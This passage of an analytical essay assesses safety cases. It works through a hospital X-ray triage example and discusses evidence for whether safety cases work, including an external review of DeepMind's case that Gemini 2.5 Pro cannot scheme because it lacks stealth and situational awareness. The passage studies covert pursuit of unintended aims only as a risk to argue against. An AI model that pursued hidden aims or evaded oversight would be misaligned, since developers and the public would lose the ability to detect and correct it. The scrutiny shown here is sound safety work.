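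The owners also need a shared glossary, because the safety assessor uses ε for a bound on the pfd and the privacy engineer uses it for a bound on leakage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this kind of problem about a much larger case spanning AI safety, physical engineering, human factors and governance. It recommends analysing the concepts systematically, preferably with automated tools.

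The monitoring would probably miss a network with twice the permitted pfd. Excluding minority patients, whose scans radiologists read anyway, the network sends about 180 scans a day to the routine queue, and radiologists read 18 of them the same day. If the pfd for these patients is exactly at the limit, radiologists should find three or four missed urgent scans in six months. If the hospital suspends the network when they find eight in that time, it would suspend a network at the limit about 2.5 percent of the time, but one with twice the permitted pfd only about 39 percent of the time. Reading half the routine scans and raising the threshold for suspension would catch the doubling about nine times in ten, but would use up much of the time the network was meant to save.

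Zhao and colleagues describe a sensible approach for when evidence is limited. The operator accepts the risk, restricts how people use the system, and relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows. The one-hour rule is such a restriction, and the hospital could drop it once the system has a good enough record with the minority.

As the case stands, the hospital should not switch the network on. The claim about age groups has no supporting evidence, although the archived scans could probably supply it in a few weeks. The tuberculosis clinic's patients are a harder problem because they bear a risk and get no benefit. Removing their scans would mean training a new network and reopening every claim. Giving the clinic free use of the network would not affect the evidence, but it would help only the patients who still go there. The vendor could also ask the patients what they would accept, although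 this would have been easier before it used their scans.

### Whether safety cases work

This effort assumes that assurance cases make systems safer, and the evidence for that is thin. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries did the same after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues, who base their proposal on the method, acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that it is an effective way to regulate. They say industries adopt it because it looks sensible. Safety cases can also turn into a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety, as a review highlighted after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

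Research on improving the method has a similar gap. Odu and colleagues describe a survey by Graydon of 20 studies that proposed putting assurance arguments into formal logic. Much of that work speculated about the benefits without demonstrating them.

Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to produce a convincing argument may well stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that in a proper safety case, developers gather evidence about risk from the start of development until the system is retired, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written at the end.

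That is a good description of what a safety case should be, but it does not show that companies under commercial pressure will write safety cases that way. The Nimrod review suggests that experienced organisations sometimes don't.

Feakins and colleagues are more critical of recent safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. In their view, these cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing the tests is only part of the argument. They add that AI developers who use the term "safety case" without adopting the methods cannot appeal to the record of safety cases in other industries. The point is sound, but given Habli and colleagues' admission, that record shows only that many industries use safety cases, not that the cases prevented accidents.

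The most useful recent evidence comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months looking for flaws in a safety case published by Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind had argued that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, because this would require both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and the model lacked at least one of them.

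The reviewers found that the case did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply a definition that included losses above $1 billion. The case did not specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or which staff would use it. The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires stealth. One was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 although nobody had hidden anything. Their other example, a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012, is weaker because it cost about $460 million, less than half their threshold.

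The reviewers also weighed how strongly the test results supported the claims. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but the resulting figures were not directly useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that the tests only weakly confirmed the stronger claims about the model's limits.

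This is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults in an argument once someone has written it down. It doesn't show that any system became safer as a result. The developer also had to publish the argument first, and the reviewers had too little information to judge some parts of it.

Their search for counterexamples would suit the X-ray case. The monitoring plan assumes that a radiologist who reads a misrouted scan will recognise it as urgent. A reviewer could test this assumption by slipping known urgent scans, with faint signs of a collapsed lung, into the daily sample and counting how many the radiologists recognise as urgent.
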